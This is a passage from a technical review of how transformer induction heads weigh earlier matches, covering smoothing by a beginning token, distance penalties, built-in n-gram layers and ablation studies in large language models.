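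### Pseudo-counts from the beginning token

A special token at the start of the sequence gives the head another way to smooth. In the construction, this token carries the value $1/|V|$ for every token in the vocabulary, so attention to it supports all of them equally. Its score $\kappa$ is the same whatever the sequence contains. Suppose that $e^\kappa = \alpha |V| e^{kb}$, which makes the beginning token weigh as much as $\alpha|V|$ full matches. For large $b$ the prediction becomes

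$$p(v) = \frac{N(v) + \alpha}{N + \alpha|V|}$$

where $N$ is the number of times the full context has occurred and $N(v)$ the number of times $v$ followed it. With $\alpha = 1$ this is Laplace smoothing.

In the sequence A B A B A B A C A, with one-token contexts and three possible tokens, the beginning token weighs as much as three matches. It gets 3/7 of the attention, and each of the four tokens that follow an earlier A gets 1/7. The beginning token's share is split equally among A, B and C, so B's probability is 3/7 + 1/7 = 4/7, C's is 2/7 and A's is 1/7, as the formula requires. With 400 matches, the beginning token's share would fall to 3/403. If the current token is new, there are no matches, so the beginning token gets all the attention and each possible token has probability 1/3.

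### Trained models on two kinds of chain

D'Angelo and colleagues tested both mechanisms on chains over five tokens in which the next token depends on the last two. There are 25 such two-token contexts, so each appears little more than once on average in a sequence of 32 tokens. With so few examples, raw counts are almost useless for prediction. If each context's probabilities are drawn from a flat distribution, the token that follows a context's second appearance has a 2/3 chance of differing from the one that followed its first. A predictor that uses raw fractions would give any such different token a probability of zero.

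They compared three kinds of model. The first was the construction, with only the matching strengths left to set or train. The second had the same simplified architecture, without MLPs, but all its weights were trainable. The third was a standard two-layer transformer with vectors of 64 numbers and an MLP. Training ran for a million steps of 32 sequences each, and only the prediction after the last token contributed to the loss. They measured the KL divergence from the true probabilities, as Edelman and colleagues had done.

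In the first set of experiments, each context had its own independent probabilities, so that one context carried no information about another. Without a beginning token and with $b = 100$, the construction performed like raw counting and did badly on short sequences. It came close to the best possible prediction when $b$ rose with the sequence length $T$ according to the approximation

$$b \approx \ln\left(1 + \frac{|V|}{\big(1 + \alpha|V|^{k+1}/(T-k-1)\big)^{1/k} - 1}\right)$$

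For these chains, that means strengths of about 1.6 at 32 tokens, 2.6 at 128 and 4.4 at 1,024. The trained models also spread their attention over full and partial matches. Partial matches carry no information about the current context on these chains, but averaging over many unrelated positions gives the five tokens roughly equal weight, so the partial matches can serve as pseudo-counts.

When D'Angelo and colleagues added a beginning token, the construction came close to the best prediction even at $b = 100$. The trained models switched to the same solution. They attended to full matches and the beginning token, and largely stopped using partial matches.

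The second set of experiments gave the partial matches something to contribute. D'Angelo and colleagues drew the probabilities for each two-token context from a distribution centred on the probabilities for its last token alone, and drew those around a common base. A predictor that had the last token's probabilities $q(v)$ would do best with

$$p(v) = \frac{N(v) + 5\,q(v)}{N + 5}$$

because the researchers set the strength of the coupling to 5. This adds five pseudo-counts, divided as $q$ prescribes. The model does not have $q$ and must estimate it from all the contexts that end in the same token, which are the partial matches.

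On these chains, all three kinds of model performed about equally well, and clearly better than any method that adds a fixed constant to the counts. The construction has only two trainable numbers, $b_1$ and $b_2$. The trained models spread attention over partial matches even though they had a beginning token, and they gave more weight to a match on the last token than to a match on the one before it. This weighting suits the way the chains were built, because only contexts with the same last token have a common centre. The best possible prediction has no simple formula here, so the comparison doesn't show how much the models could still improve.

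*Learning Source Structure* found the same sensitivity to shared structure in larger models, on chains over 64 tokens. When the current token had not appeared before, a transformer could learn about its successors only from what had followed other tokens. In these cases, the transformer's prediction after 64 tokens was 0.793 bits better than a uniform guess on chains whose rows had a common base, but less than 0.0005 bits better on chains whose rows did not.

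In the simplified model without a beginning token, D'Angelo and colleagues set up the first-layer heads to copy the tokens one and two steps back before training began, so training could only adjust them. This weakens the evidence that training discovers the circuit unaided. They leave natural text to future work, although measurements on Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, do show weighting by match length.

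Symmetry offers a partial explanation of why the heads test tokens for equality. On these chains, swapping the names of any two tokens changes nothing, and training that starts from a symmetric state preserves this symmetry. The second layer can then respond only to whether two tokens are the same, not to which tokens they are. Ordinary text doesn't have this symmetry. The argument also doesn't restrict the part of the score that depends on position, so a head could still prefer recent matches.

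### A penalty for distance

Matching strength alone cannot produce the latest-match rule, because equally good matches have equal weights at every value of $b$. The head also needs positional information. The published construction has positional terms in its second layer, but they only block the first few positions, which lack a full context, and set the score of the beginning token. They are zero at the eligible positions. D'Angelo and colleagues do not analyse a distance penalty, so the derivation below is this reference's own.

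Let the head subtract $g$ from the score for every token of distance between position $s$ and the current position $T$. If $n_s$ is the number of agreements, the weight becomes

$$w_s = e^{\,b\,n_s - g\,(T-s)}$$

For two positions $s < s'$ with equally good matches, the matching strength cancels:

$$\frac{w_s}{w_{s'}} = e^{-g\,(s'-s)}$$

At $g = 0$ the ratio is 1, so the head counts. As $g$ grows, the earlier position loses weight, and in the limit the head follows the latest-match rule. Intermediate values of $g$ give *recency weighting*, a count in which later occurrences weigh more than earlier ones.

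In A B A B A B A C A, the continuations are two tokens apart. Their weights, from latest to earliest, are in the proportions $1, q, q^2, q^3$, where $q = e^{-2g}$. C is the latest continuation, so its share of the attention on the four continuations is $1/(1+q+q^2+q^3)$. If the weight halves at each step back, the proportions are 8, 4, 2 and 1, which gives C 8/15 and B 7/15.

| Penalty $g$ per token | C | B |
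|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 (weight halves at each step) | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

C overtakes B at a penalty of about 0.30, so a head can favour the same token as the latest-match rule while nearly half its attention goes to older occurrences. To show that a head copies, an experiment has to measure how the head divides its attention, or vary the number of older occurrences and check whether the prediction changes.

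The formula also shows how much data recency weighting wastes on a Markov chain with a fixed matrix. Suppose a token recurs at regular intervals in a long sequence, and each occurrence has $q$ times the weight of the next one. The weighted average is then as noisy as an ordinary average over

$$\frac{\left(\sum_n q^n\right)^2}{\sum_n q^{2n}} = \frac{1+q}{1-q}$$

occurrences. If the weight halves each time, that number is 3, however long the sequence is. For a token that recurs every two tokens, a penalty of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of 10 occurrences and a penalty of 0.01 leaves 100. A model trained on sequences of 100 tokens would therefore lose little from a penalty of 0.01, and its loss could hardly reveal one.

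A source that changes partway through is a more sensitive test. In *Learning Source Structure*, a transformer trained only on unchanging chains read sequences in which two transition matrices were replaced after 256 tokens. At token 1,024, the change still increased its loss by 0.350 bits per prediction, close to the 0.345 bits expected of a Bayesian predictor that assumes a constant source. With a penalty of even 0.01 per token, transitions from before the change would by then have carried less than a thousandth of the weight of the latest ones. The result therefore suggests nearly equal weighting, although it was measured on the whole model's output, not on a single head.

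### Distance penalties in real architectures

Some language models have exactly this penalty built in. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) introduced ALiBi, which replaces the usual position information with a fixed penalty per token of distance. Each head has its own penalty, and in a layer of eight heads they range from 1/2 down to 1/256. Given equal match scores in A B A B A B A C A, the head with the largest penalty would give C 0.64 of the attention on the four continuations, which is close to copying, and the head with the smallest would give it 0.25, which is practically a count. Even with the smallest penalty, an occurrence 1,000 tokens further back gets only about a fiftieth of the weight.

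The linear penalty produces the exponential decay. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) points out that this decay resembles the one in ACT-R, a psychological model of human memory. A penalty can shift attention towards later positions even when the matches are not equal. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) proves that, whatever the other scores are, strengthening a penalty that grows with distance never increases the total attention on the first $m$ positions, for any $m$.

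However, a linear penalty is an awkward way to implement the latest-match rule, because it applies to matching and non-matching positions alike. One additional agreement offsets $b/g$ tokens of distance. If $g = 1$ and the last occurrence is 200 tokens back, $b$ must be well over 200, or the head will attend to recent tokens that do not match. The latest-match rule therefore needs a large $g$ and a far larger $b$.

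*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) avoids the problem by building the rule into the attention mechanism. Its heads turn queries and keys into strings of plus and minus ones, and each query attends only to the latest identical key. If no key matches, the head returns zeros. During text generation, such a head can store its keys in a dictionary, where a new value overwrites the old one under the same key. This erases the earlier continuations, so the head cannot count them even if counting would improve its prediction.

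The hard rule provides no gradient for training, so Brösamle begins with a softer version in which each position, starting from the most recent, takes a fraction of the attention left over by later positions. If every match takes half and other positions take nothing, four matches get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Attention now halves with each match instead of with each token, as it did before, so the gaps between matches make no difference. Training then gradually raises the fraction for an exact match towards 1.

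Brösamle trained language models of up to 834 million parameters with these heads alone. The larger models had about the same loss as ordinary transformers slightly more than half their size, and they were clearly worse at predicting repeated rare phrases. Part of that deficit may arise because the heads can't average over several matches. But they also can't use inexact matches, and Brösamle regards his training method as a first attempt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of copying only the latest match.

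## Building n-gram heads into language models

Brösamle built the latest-match rule into language models. Two years earlier, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) had built in the counting rule, in *In-Context Language Learning*. They added *n-gram heads*, named after the term for a run of n tokens. These are fixed induction heads that look for earlier appearances of the last one, two or three tokens and average over every match. Adding them made the models better at predicting ordinary text. The idea came from transformers they had trained on a harder problem than a Markov chain.

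### Strings from an unfamiliar language

Each sequence in this task holds 10 to 20 strings from one randomly generated formal language, and the model has to predict every next symbol. A finite automaton, a small machine with 4 to 12 states, defines the language. One to four arrows lead from each state to other states, and each arrow carries a symbol. To produce a string, the automaton follows arrows at random and outputs their symbols. A string has up to 50 symbols, and a whole sequence averages about 380. The test languages do not appear in training, so a model must infer the language from the strings it has already read.

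Unlike in a Markov chain, the next symbol's probabilities depend on the automaton's state, which is not in the model's input. Suppose one arrow labeled *a* leads to state 2 and another to state 4. After an *a*, the automaton could be in either state, but the symbols before the *a* may show which, so matching on more than one preceding token helps predict the next one.

All arrows out of a state are equally likely, which makes the task a weak test of counting, because which continuations a context has had matters much more than how often it had each of them. Accuracy, one of the two measures that Akyürek and colleagues used, is the share of positions at which the model's top-ranked symbol is one that the language allows, so it ignores frequencies altogether. A head that copied a single continuation would always pass this test, provided that it matched enough tokens to identify the state. The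 other measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. This measure does penalise pure copying, because a predictor that puts all its probability on one of four allowed symbols is at a distance of 0.75 from the truth.

Transformers clearly outperformed the nine other architectures in the comparison over a wide range of training-set sizes. No architecture did well with a single layer. The differences were much smaller on associative recall, an older task in which each key keeps the same value throughout the sequence, so counting and copying give the same answer.

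### Attention, probes and predictions

Akyürek and colleagues first examined attention in a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 were previous-token heads. Layer 2 copies the previous token into each position, and layer 3 then copies both tokens from the position before, so each position ends up with the two tokens that precede it. The head in layer 5 uses this information. When the input ended in *n h*, it attended to all the symbols that had followed an earlier *n h*, whether or not the automaton had produced them from the same state.

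This is the pattern of a counting head that matches two tokens. The two-layer models of Edelman and colleagues matched two tokens with several first-layer heads, whereas the deeper model stacks two previous-token heads. However, the evidence is an attention map of part of one sequence, and it does not measure how evenly the head divides its attention.

The next test used probes, small separate networks trained to predict a quantity from a model's internal vectors. A probe received the vector at one position and a candidate next symbol, and predicted how often that symbol had followed the current context, either as a raw count or as a fraction of all continuations. Another probe predicted only whether the symbol had ever followed the context.

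Probes recovered the fraction of times each continuation followed a one- or two-token context more easily from transformers than from the other architectures, but this was not true of raw counts. A counting head would produce this difference because its output holds fractions rather than counts. However, probing can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The equal probabilities in the task also weaken the result, because a model that registered only which continuations had occurred could guess their fractions fairly well.

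Akyürek and colleagues compared the predictions of a 12-layer transformer with those of simpler predictors. Some count continuations and back off to shorter contexts. Others are small networks that take only the sequence's n-gram statistics as input and learn how to weight them.

| Predictor | Distance from the transformer |
|---|---|
| Same transformer, another random seed | 0.11 |
| Small network, given fractions | 0.16 |
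| Small network, given only which continuations occurred | 0.18 |
| Counting after the last two tokens | 0.21 |
| Counting after the last token | 0.25 |
| Small network, given raw counts | 0.26 |
| Automaton inferred from the strings | 0.31 |
| True probabilities | 0.36 |

The transformer's predictions were closer to those of the n-gram predictors than to the truth, which suggests that it relied on n-gram statistics and did not reconstruct the automaton. A two-layer transformer was closer to one-token counting (a distance of 0.20) than to two-token counting (0.25), which is expected if matching longer contexts takes more layers. There is little evidence that the transformer used frequencies. Giving the small network the frequency of each continuation, instead of only whether it had occurred, brought its predictions only 0.02 closer to the transformer's. The comparison also lacks a predictor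 that uses a single match.

### The fixed layer

Akyürek and colleagues then wrote the attention pattern of the layer-5 head into a layer that does not have to learn it. Their formula for the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$A(n)_{ij} \propto \mathbf{1}\left[\left(\bigwedge_{k=1}^{n} x_{i-k} = x_{j-k-1}\right) \wedge (i > j)\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if all $n$ comparisons hold and $j$ is earlier than $i$, and 0 otherwise. As printed, the formula is off by one position and leaves out the current token $x_i$. The Python code in the appendix includes it. The set of matching positions in the code is

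$$M_n(i) = \{\, j < i : x_{j-k} = x_{i-k+1} \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, n \,\}$$

and each position in this set gets the weight $1/|M_n(i)|$. The layer therefore averages over all matches, however old they are. A footnote confirms that it "attends uniformly to all matching contexts". If nothing matches, all the weights are zero, so the layer needs no attention sink.

In the sequence D A C E A B E A B E A B D A, the one-token head gives three quarters of its attention to the Bs and a quarter to C. The two-token head gives all of its attention to C, because D A has occurred only once before and C followed it. The three-token head attends to nothing, because there is no earlier B D A.

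The layer's output at position $i$ is

$$W_1 h_i + W_2 \sum_{j} A(n)_{ij}\, h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the model's internal vector at position $j$, and training sets the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. The head averages these vectors, not the tokens themselves. Late in a network, such a vector holds much more than the identity of one token, so the layer can pass on more than the frequencies of the continuations.

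Akyürek and colleagues inserted heads for one, two and three tokens in succession, so the rest of the model can rely on shorter matches when longer ones are missing. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* gets a similar mixture of longer and shorter matches from one head by giving weight to partial matches.

They first tried the layers in two recurrent alternatives to the transformer, which compress all previous input into a fixed-size state. RetNet weakens older content by a fixed factor per token, a form of recency weighting. In the gated linear attention model (GLA), the factor depends on the input. The table gives each model's distance from the true probabilities and its accuracy on the formal languages after training on 2,500 sequences.

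| Tokens matched by the added heads | RetNet distance | RetNet accuracy | GLA distance | GLA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added heads | 0.392 | 0.800 | 0.624 | 0.526 |
| 1 | 0.310 | 0.814 | 0.302 | 0.819 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.229 | 0.925 | 0.211 | 0.929 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.217 | 0.940 | 0.207 | 0.946 |

An ordinary transformer reached a distance of 0.203 and an accuracy of 0.926. Two-token matching brought both recurrent models close to those scores, and the three-token heads added little.

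### The effect on natural text

To test this on ordinary language, Akyürek and colleagues trained 340-million-parameter models on 7 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of mostly web text. In each model, they replaced the second and second-to-last layers with groups of three n-gram layers. Each group had as many parameters as the transformer layer it replaced, so the gain does not come from a larger model.

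They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Without n-gram layers | One-token matching only | One, two and three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.96 | not run | 15.82 (−6.7%) |
| RetNet | 16.55 | not run | 15.86 (−4.2%) |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.54 (−0.7%) | 15.24 (−2.6%) |

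The transformer improved most. Its drop of 1.14 points amounts to about 0.07 nats per token, so the actual next token received about 7% more probability on (geometric) average. It still performed slightly worse than the GLA model that had no n-gram layers.

Longer matches also helped the GLA model. Perplexity fell by 0.11 when all six added layers used one-token matching, and by 0.41 when those layers covered all three match lengths. Both versions have the same number of layers and parameters, so the difference comes from what the heads match. Akyürek and colleagues report a single figure for each model, with no spread over random seeds, which makes the 0.11 drop less certain than the larger ones.

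### What the gain implies about counting

The lower perplexity shows that averages over earlier matches help to predict text, and that the models were not already getting all of this benefit. It is not evidence that ordinary language models contain counting heads, because a transformer that already computed these averages perfectly should gain little from a layer that supplied them again. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that models of this size are not good at learning such heads from text.

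That conclusion is also limited because the models may have learned heads of this kind late or imprecisely, while the fixed layer matched perfectly from the first training step. The models trained on seven billion tokens, about a hundredth of the full SlimPajama corpus, and a longer run would give them more time to form their own heads. Larger models might also gain less from the fixed layer. Akyürek and colleagues left longer training and larger models to future work.

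The experiment also does not test whether averaging works better than copying. Keeping only the largest $j$ in $M_n(i)$ would turn the layer into a latest-match layer with the same parameters, but the researchers did not run that version. They mention a similar layer by Simran Arora and colleagues that matches one token and learns its attention weights. That layer could learn to favour some matches over others, but they did not compare it with their own in the experiment.

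The missing comparison with a copying layer matters more because longer matches help. Every occurrence of a three-token context is also an occurrence of its last two tokens, so a longer context never has more matches than a shorter one. When there is only one match, or all matches have the same continuation, averaging and copying promote the same token. Longer matches account for roughly three quarters of the total gain in the GLA model, so a copying layer might have achieved much of that gain.

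### Later insertions

Later studies of such layers have each used one rule without comparing it with the other. Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, put the same averaging layer into a 20-million-parameter transformer that learns to act by trial and error. Such a model trains on the recorded learning histories of other agents, then improves at a new task without changing its weights. In a grid world where the agent must find a key and then a door, the model with the layer performed almost perfectly after training on 7.5 million recorded steps, while the model without it levelled off much lower on the same data. The original version of the method used about 205 million steps, 27 times as many, but that figure comes from an earlier paper, not from a run under identical conditions.

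The length of the match made no clear difference. In a three-dimensional environment, the scores were 0.74 with one-token matching, 0.71 with up to two tokens and 0.76 with up to three. When Zisman and colleagues shuffled the attention pattern so that the layer averaged over the wrong positions, the score fell to 0.51, compared with 0.52 for a model without the layer. The gain therefore depends on finding the right positions, but this test does not show whether the model needs all of them or could do as well with only the most recent one.

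*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) tried to strengthen copying through the training data instead of the architecture. It compared models trained on natural text mixed with short copying exercises to models trained only on natural text, using the same amount of computation for both. The models had 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. Those trained without the exercises had lower perplexity on held-out text at every size, though the gap shrank as the models grew. This is weak evidence against copying heads, since the exercises left less computation for training on natural text.

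A copying layer did help a larger model. *ROSA-Tuning* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added one to a version of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-1.7B with attention limited to the last 2,048 tokens. The layer translates the model's internal vectors into many parallel streams of symbols, with 16 possible symbols in each. For each stream, it finds the longest stretch of most recent symbols that has occurred before, goes to the latest earlier occurrence and reads what came next. The rule combines longest match with latest match, but applies them to learned symbols instead of tokens.

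The average score on six long-text tasks rose from 29.4 to 57.1, close to the 59.2 of the same model with unrestricted attention. More than half of the increase came from a test of finding a fact planted in a long text, for which one occurrence is usually enough. Zheng and colleagues also trained their model on about 37 billion further tokens before comparing it with the released version, so the extra training may explain part of the increase. The layer as a whole can copy from more than one place. Each stream selects a single occurrence, but different streams can select different ones, and the model receives all their results together.

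## Language models given one token with several different continuations

The n-gram layers had a built-in matching rule, but an ordinary language model has to learn a rule from text. A direct way to find out what it learned is to give it a prompt where the same token appears with different continuations. Farrell did this with a two-layer attention-only language model in *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, an undated blog post.

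### Two continuations in a two-layer model

Each 13-token prompt began with a start token, a random token and the pair A B, and ended in A. The pair A C appeared somewhere in between, and different random tokens filled the remaining places. Farrell tried seven positions for A C and averaged the model's predictions over 2,000 random prompts for each position. B and C each follow A once, so the counting rule gives them equal probability. The latest-match rule always predicts C. The longest-match rule produces a tie, because the token before the last A differs from the token before each earlier A.

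When the pair A C was far from the end, the model gave B and C about the same probability. When the second A was within four tokens of the last one, C became clearly more likely, while B's probability hardly changed. Similarly, the induction head attended from the last A to B in every arrangement, and also to C, more strongly the closer C was. A latest-match head would not have attended to B, so a count with some recency weighting describes this head better.

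The bias towards recent tokens also appeared on random sequences of 48 tokens. Farrell removed the model's position embeddings and switched off seven of the eight heads in the first layer, and the bias remained for almost any choice of seven. He tentatively explains this by suggesting that most first-layer heads average over all the tokens so far when the tokens are random. An average of $n$ unrelated vectors of similar length is shorter than each of them by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. The output of these heads at position 50 is therefore about a fifth as long as their output at position 2, so the induction head's keys change with position even though the input contains no position information.

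This account works only if the vectors lower a position's attention score to begin with, so that shrinking them raises it, and Farrell did not test this. It also doesn't explain why C's probability stayed level at first and rose only near the end, since the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ changes fastest at the start of a sequence. Because all the prompts had the same length, the test can't separate the effect of being close to the last A from the effect of being far from the start.

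The difference would matter in long texts. An average over 1,005 vectors is only about 0.25% shorter than one over 1,000, so if this causes the tilt, the head would weight neighbouring occurrences nearly equally late in the text. A fixed penalty per token of distance would be just as strong there as at the beginning.

### Repeated anchors in larger models

*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on seven models with public weights. Four are transformers with seven to nine billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5), and three are recurrent (Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and RecurrentGemma).

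Each prompt repeats one randomly chosen token, the anchor. A gap of random tokens follows each appearance, and the prompt ends with the anchor once more. The first token of each gap is a continuation. Models assign some tokens higher probability than others regardless of context, so Bajaj and colleagues drew the gap tokens in the same way at every position and averaged over 5,000 prompts per condition. Any bias toward particular tokens then raises the probability of early and late continuations equally, and any remaining difference must come from position.

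In all seven models, the average probability had a peak at the continuation of every occurrence of the anchor. The latest-match rule would have produced only the last peak, and the counting rule would have produced peaks of equal height, but the heights differed. Mistral favoured late continuations, Falcon-Mamba favoured early ones, and RecurrentGemma favoured both ends over the middle. Gemma's highest peak was in the middle when the anchor had occurred only a few times, and moved towards the end when it had occurred more often. Recency weighting could describe Mistral, but not a preference for early or middle occurrences. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that attention sinks may favour early occurrences in transformers.

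Each continuation in this test normally follows the anchor once, so their counts are equal. The peaks therefore suggest that models draw on many occurrences, but they do not show that a continuation seen three times gets three times the weight of one seen once. Testing this would require a prompt such as A B A B A B A C A.

The peaks are also small in absolute terms, because the models predicted that the anchor would keep recurring. But small probabilities are not evidence against counting. With ten occurrences, a pseudo-count of 1 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (roughly that of Llama 3.1), the best prediction for a random Markov chain would give each continuation $2/128{,}010$, or about 0.000016.

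### Removing the induction heads

To test whether induction heads cause the peaks, Bajaj and colleagues ranked each transformer's heads by induction score and switched off the top 1, 10, 50 or 100. As a control, they switched off the same numbers of random heads from outside the top 100. In 13 of the 16 comparisons, the average probability of a continuation fell more when they switched off induction heads than when they switched off random ones. In the other three, which involved one or ten heads, the difference was small. The table gives the results for 100 heads.

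| Model | Fall without 100 induction heads | Fall without 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.000224 | −0.000002 |
| Qwen | 0.000079 | 0.000032 |
| Mistral | 0.000059 | 0.000000 |
| Gemma | 0.000015 | 0.000007 |

For Llama, the fall is nearly 30 times the probability a token would have under a uniform guess over the vocabulary. For Gemma, the fall differs only slightly from that for random heads. The recurrent models also lost most of their preference for continuations when Bajaj and colleagues removed the 10% of internal channels that contributed most to it. In Falcon-Mamba, for example, this preference fell by 90%, compared with 39% when random channels were removed. Models without attention therefore also produce peaks at every continuation, so such peaks are not proof of induction heads.

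The ablation also does not show how any one head divides its attention. Removing a hundred heads would lower all the peaks whether they were counting heads or heads that each copied a different occurrence.

A companion study, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), removed up to 300 heads from the same four families of transformers. The prompt was a list of 500 random words followed by a repeat of one word from the middle. That word had appeared only once before, so every rule predicts the same continuation, but the effects are larger and clearer. The base version of Gemma gave the continuation a probability of 0.071 when intact, 0.053 without the top 20 induction heads and 0.002 without the top 30. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral gave it a probability of 0.014 without 100 induction heads and 0.069 without 100 random heads. Llama gave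 it a probability of only about 0.001 even when intact.

Removing random heads usually raised the continuation's probability, which suggests that other heads counteract induction in the intact model. A model's output may therefore understate how much its induction heads promote the continuation, and it is a poor guide to those heads' weights.

### One preceding token as a cue

In the second experiment of *Beyond Semantics*, the token before each occurrence of the anchor distinguishes it from the others. The prompt contains five three-token episodes with the anchor A in the middle, each with its own first and last token, such as B A H, C A F and X A M. About 200 random tokens separate them. The prompt ends with a cue, the first two tokens of one episode, and the right answer is that episode's last token. After X A, for example, it is M. Matching on A alone doesn't favor any of the five last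 tokens. The longest-match rule always gives the right answer, while the latest-match rule does so only when the cue comes from the fifth episode.

Averaged over 500 prompts for each cue, the four transformers and RecurrentGemma usually gave the highest probability to the right token. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable, particularly when the episode was near the end. The last tokens of the other four episodes often had smaller probability peaks. A head that adds up partial matches, like the one D'Angelo and colleagues analysed, would produce these smaller peaks, but a strict longest-match rule would not. If each matching token adds 3 to the attention score, the right token gets 83% of the attention on the five candidates and each of the others gets about 4%.

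When Bajaj and colleagues switched off the top induction heads, the probabilities often spread more evenly over the five candidates. Switching off random heads usually had less effect, although removing 50 or 100 of them sometimes had a large one. Heads with high induction scores therefore seem to help the model choose between occurrences, which takes more than matching the current token.

The 2026 study, which was designed to measure recall in order, contains a harder version of this problem. The prompt has ten lists of 14 letters, with an exact copy after each of the first nine, and the model has to supply the copy of the tenth. Every list draws from the same 25 letters, so a letter in the tenth list occurs about ten times on average in the earlier lists and their copies, usually followed by a different letter than in the tenth list. A head that weighted every earlier match of the current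 letter equally would give only about an eighth of its attention to the right successor, while the latest-match and longest-match rules would both find it.

The intact models almost always continued correctly, with rates of 0.98 for the instruction-tuned Llama and 0.97 for the instruction-tuned Qwen. Removing Llama's top 50 induction heads lowered its rate to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. Qwen's rate fell to 0 without 50 induction heads and was 1.00 without 50 random heads, but removing 100 random heads also lowered it to 0. The base models' results were less regular. For example, base Llama did slightly worse after losing 25 random heads (0.46) than after losing 25 induction heads (0.54).

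Counting over single letters can't explain the intact models' success either. Other parts of the model could contribute, such as by tracking which list is current or how far the copying has progressed. But the result shows that models that spread probability over many occurrences in random text can narrow it to one when the task requires it.

### What an average over prompts can hide

Farrell's results and those of *Beyond Semantics* are averages over thousands of prompts. If B and C have equal average probabilities, the model may have split its prediction between them in every prompt, or it may have given B more probability in half of the prompts and C more in the other half. The table shows two hypothetical heads, one for each case.

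| | B and C in prompt 1 | B and C in prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting head | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Copying head | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The copying head does not necessarily select an occurrence at random. Each prompt contains different tokens, so a head biased toward some tokens will copy from different occurrences in different prompts. Bajaj and colleagues averaged over many random tokens to remove the effect of such biases on the mean, but this also hides which occurrence the head copies from in each prompt.

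The spread of the results can help test for one kind of copying, in which a model gives probability to only one of an anchor's earlier continuations in each prompt. If there are ten continuations and the model picks each equally often, the probability of a given continuation is zero in nine prompts out of ten, so its standard deviation is at least three times its mean. Over 5,000 prompts, the standard error would be at least 4.2% of the mean. A clearly smaller error would rule out this kind of copying by the model as a whole. A larger one would be inconclusive, because a model also gives some random tokens higher probability than others.

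Measuring each head in each prompt would be decisive. Take a head's attention weights on the continuations, rescale them so that they sum to one, and compute

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{s \in M} a_s^2}$$

This extends the effective number of occurrences from recency weighting to any set of weights. An even split over ten continuations gives 10, and a single choice gives 1. In the table, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 2 for the counting head and 1 for the copying head in both prompts, but averaging the weights before computing $n_{\text{eff}}$ would give 2 for both heads. The rescaling removes the attention that goes to a sink.

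Output probabilities can't replace this measurement, even within one prompt. If five heads each copy the continuation of a different occurrence, the model spreads its prediction over five continuations even though none of its heads counts. Attention maps averaged over heads have the same problem.

Examining individual trials can change how a model's errors are explained. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave 15 models a different task, the N-back test, in which one has to say whether each letter in a stream matches the letter N places earlier. On most trials where the letters matched but the model failed to report it, the attention heads responsible for the task had attended to the right letter, and the error arose in how the model used it. These heads attended elsewhere on only 16% of such misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. Averages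 alone had left blurred attention as a possible explanation, because attention averaged over trials peaks at the right letter but also spills onto its neighbours.

By contrast, when a model wrongly reported a match (a false alarm) because the letter had appeared one place too early or too late, a neighbouring position had received more attention than the right one in at least 91% of cases. Averaging over all trials would merge these two kinds of error.

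### Asking for the latest value

In many practical tasks, only the latest continuation is right. A patient's record may list blood pressure several times, but only the last entry gives the current reading. Psychologists use the term *proactive interference* for the way older memories disrupt the recall of newer ones. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) adapted a test of this effect for language models.

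The prompts contain entries such as "visual art: Braque", which assign values to 46 keys in a random interleaved order. Each key receives between 3 and 400 values, and the model has to report the last one for every key. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of values per key doubled. The decline was slower in larger models, but it occurred at every size from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. When each key had few values, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last one. As the number grew, they came from much further back, and at the highest numbers many were values that had never appeared.

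Telling the models to forget earlier values barely helped. In some tests, the errors then clustered around the instruction. The models improved more when given a fake exchange in which an assistant had already answered a question about the earlier entries, perhaps because the exchange marked those entries as part of a finished task.

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested 39 models on similar prompts, asking for either the first or the latest value of a key. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per key to 3% with 300. Accuracy on the first value was 96% with 50 values per key and 25% with 300. Of the 9,753 wrong answers to the question about the latest value, 56% were earlier values of the same key, 42.5% contained no value, and only 0.2% were values that had not appeared in the prompt.

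With 200 or more values per key, a model's accuracy on the latest value in a given session tended to be either above 85% or below 5%, so a middling average may be far from the accuracy in almost every session. The models also differed widely. On a summary score with a maximum of about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus reached 170 for the latest value and OpenAI's o1 only 22, although o1 had one of the best scores for the first value.

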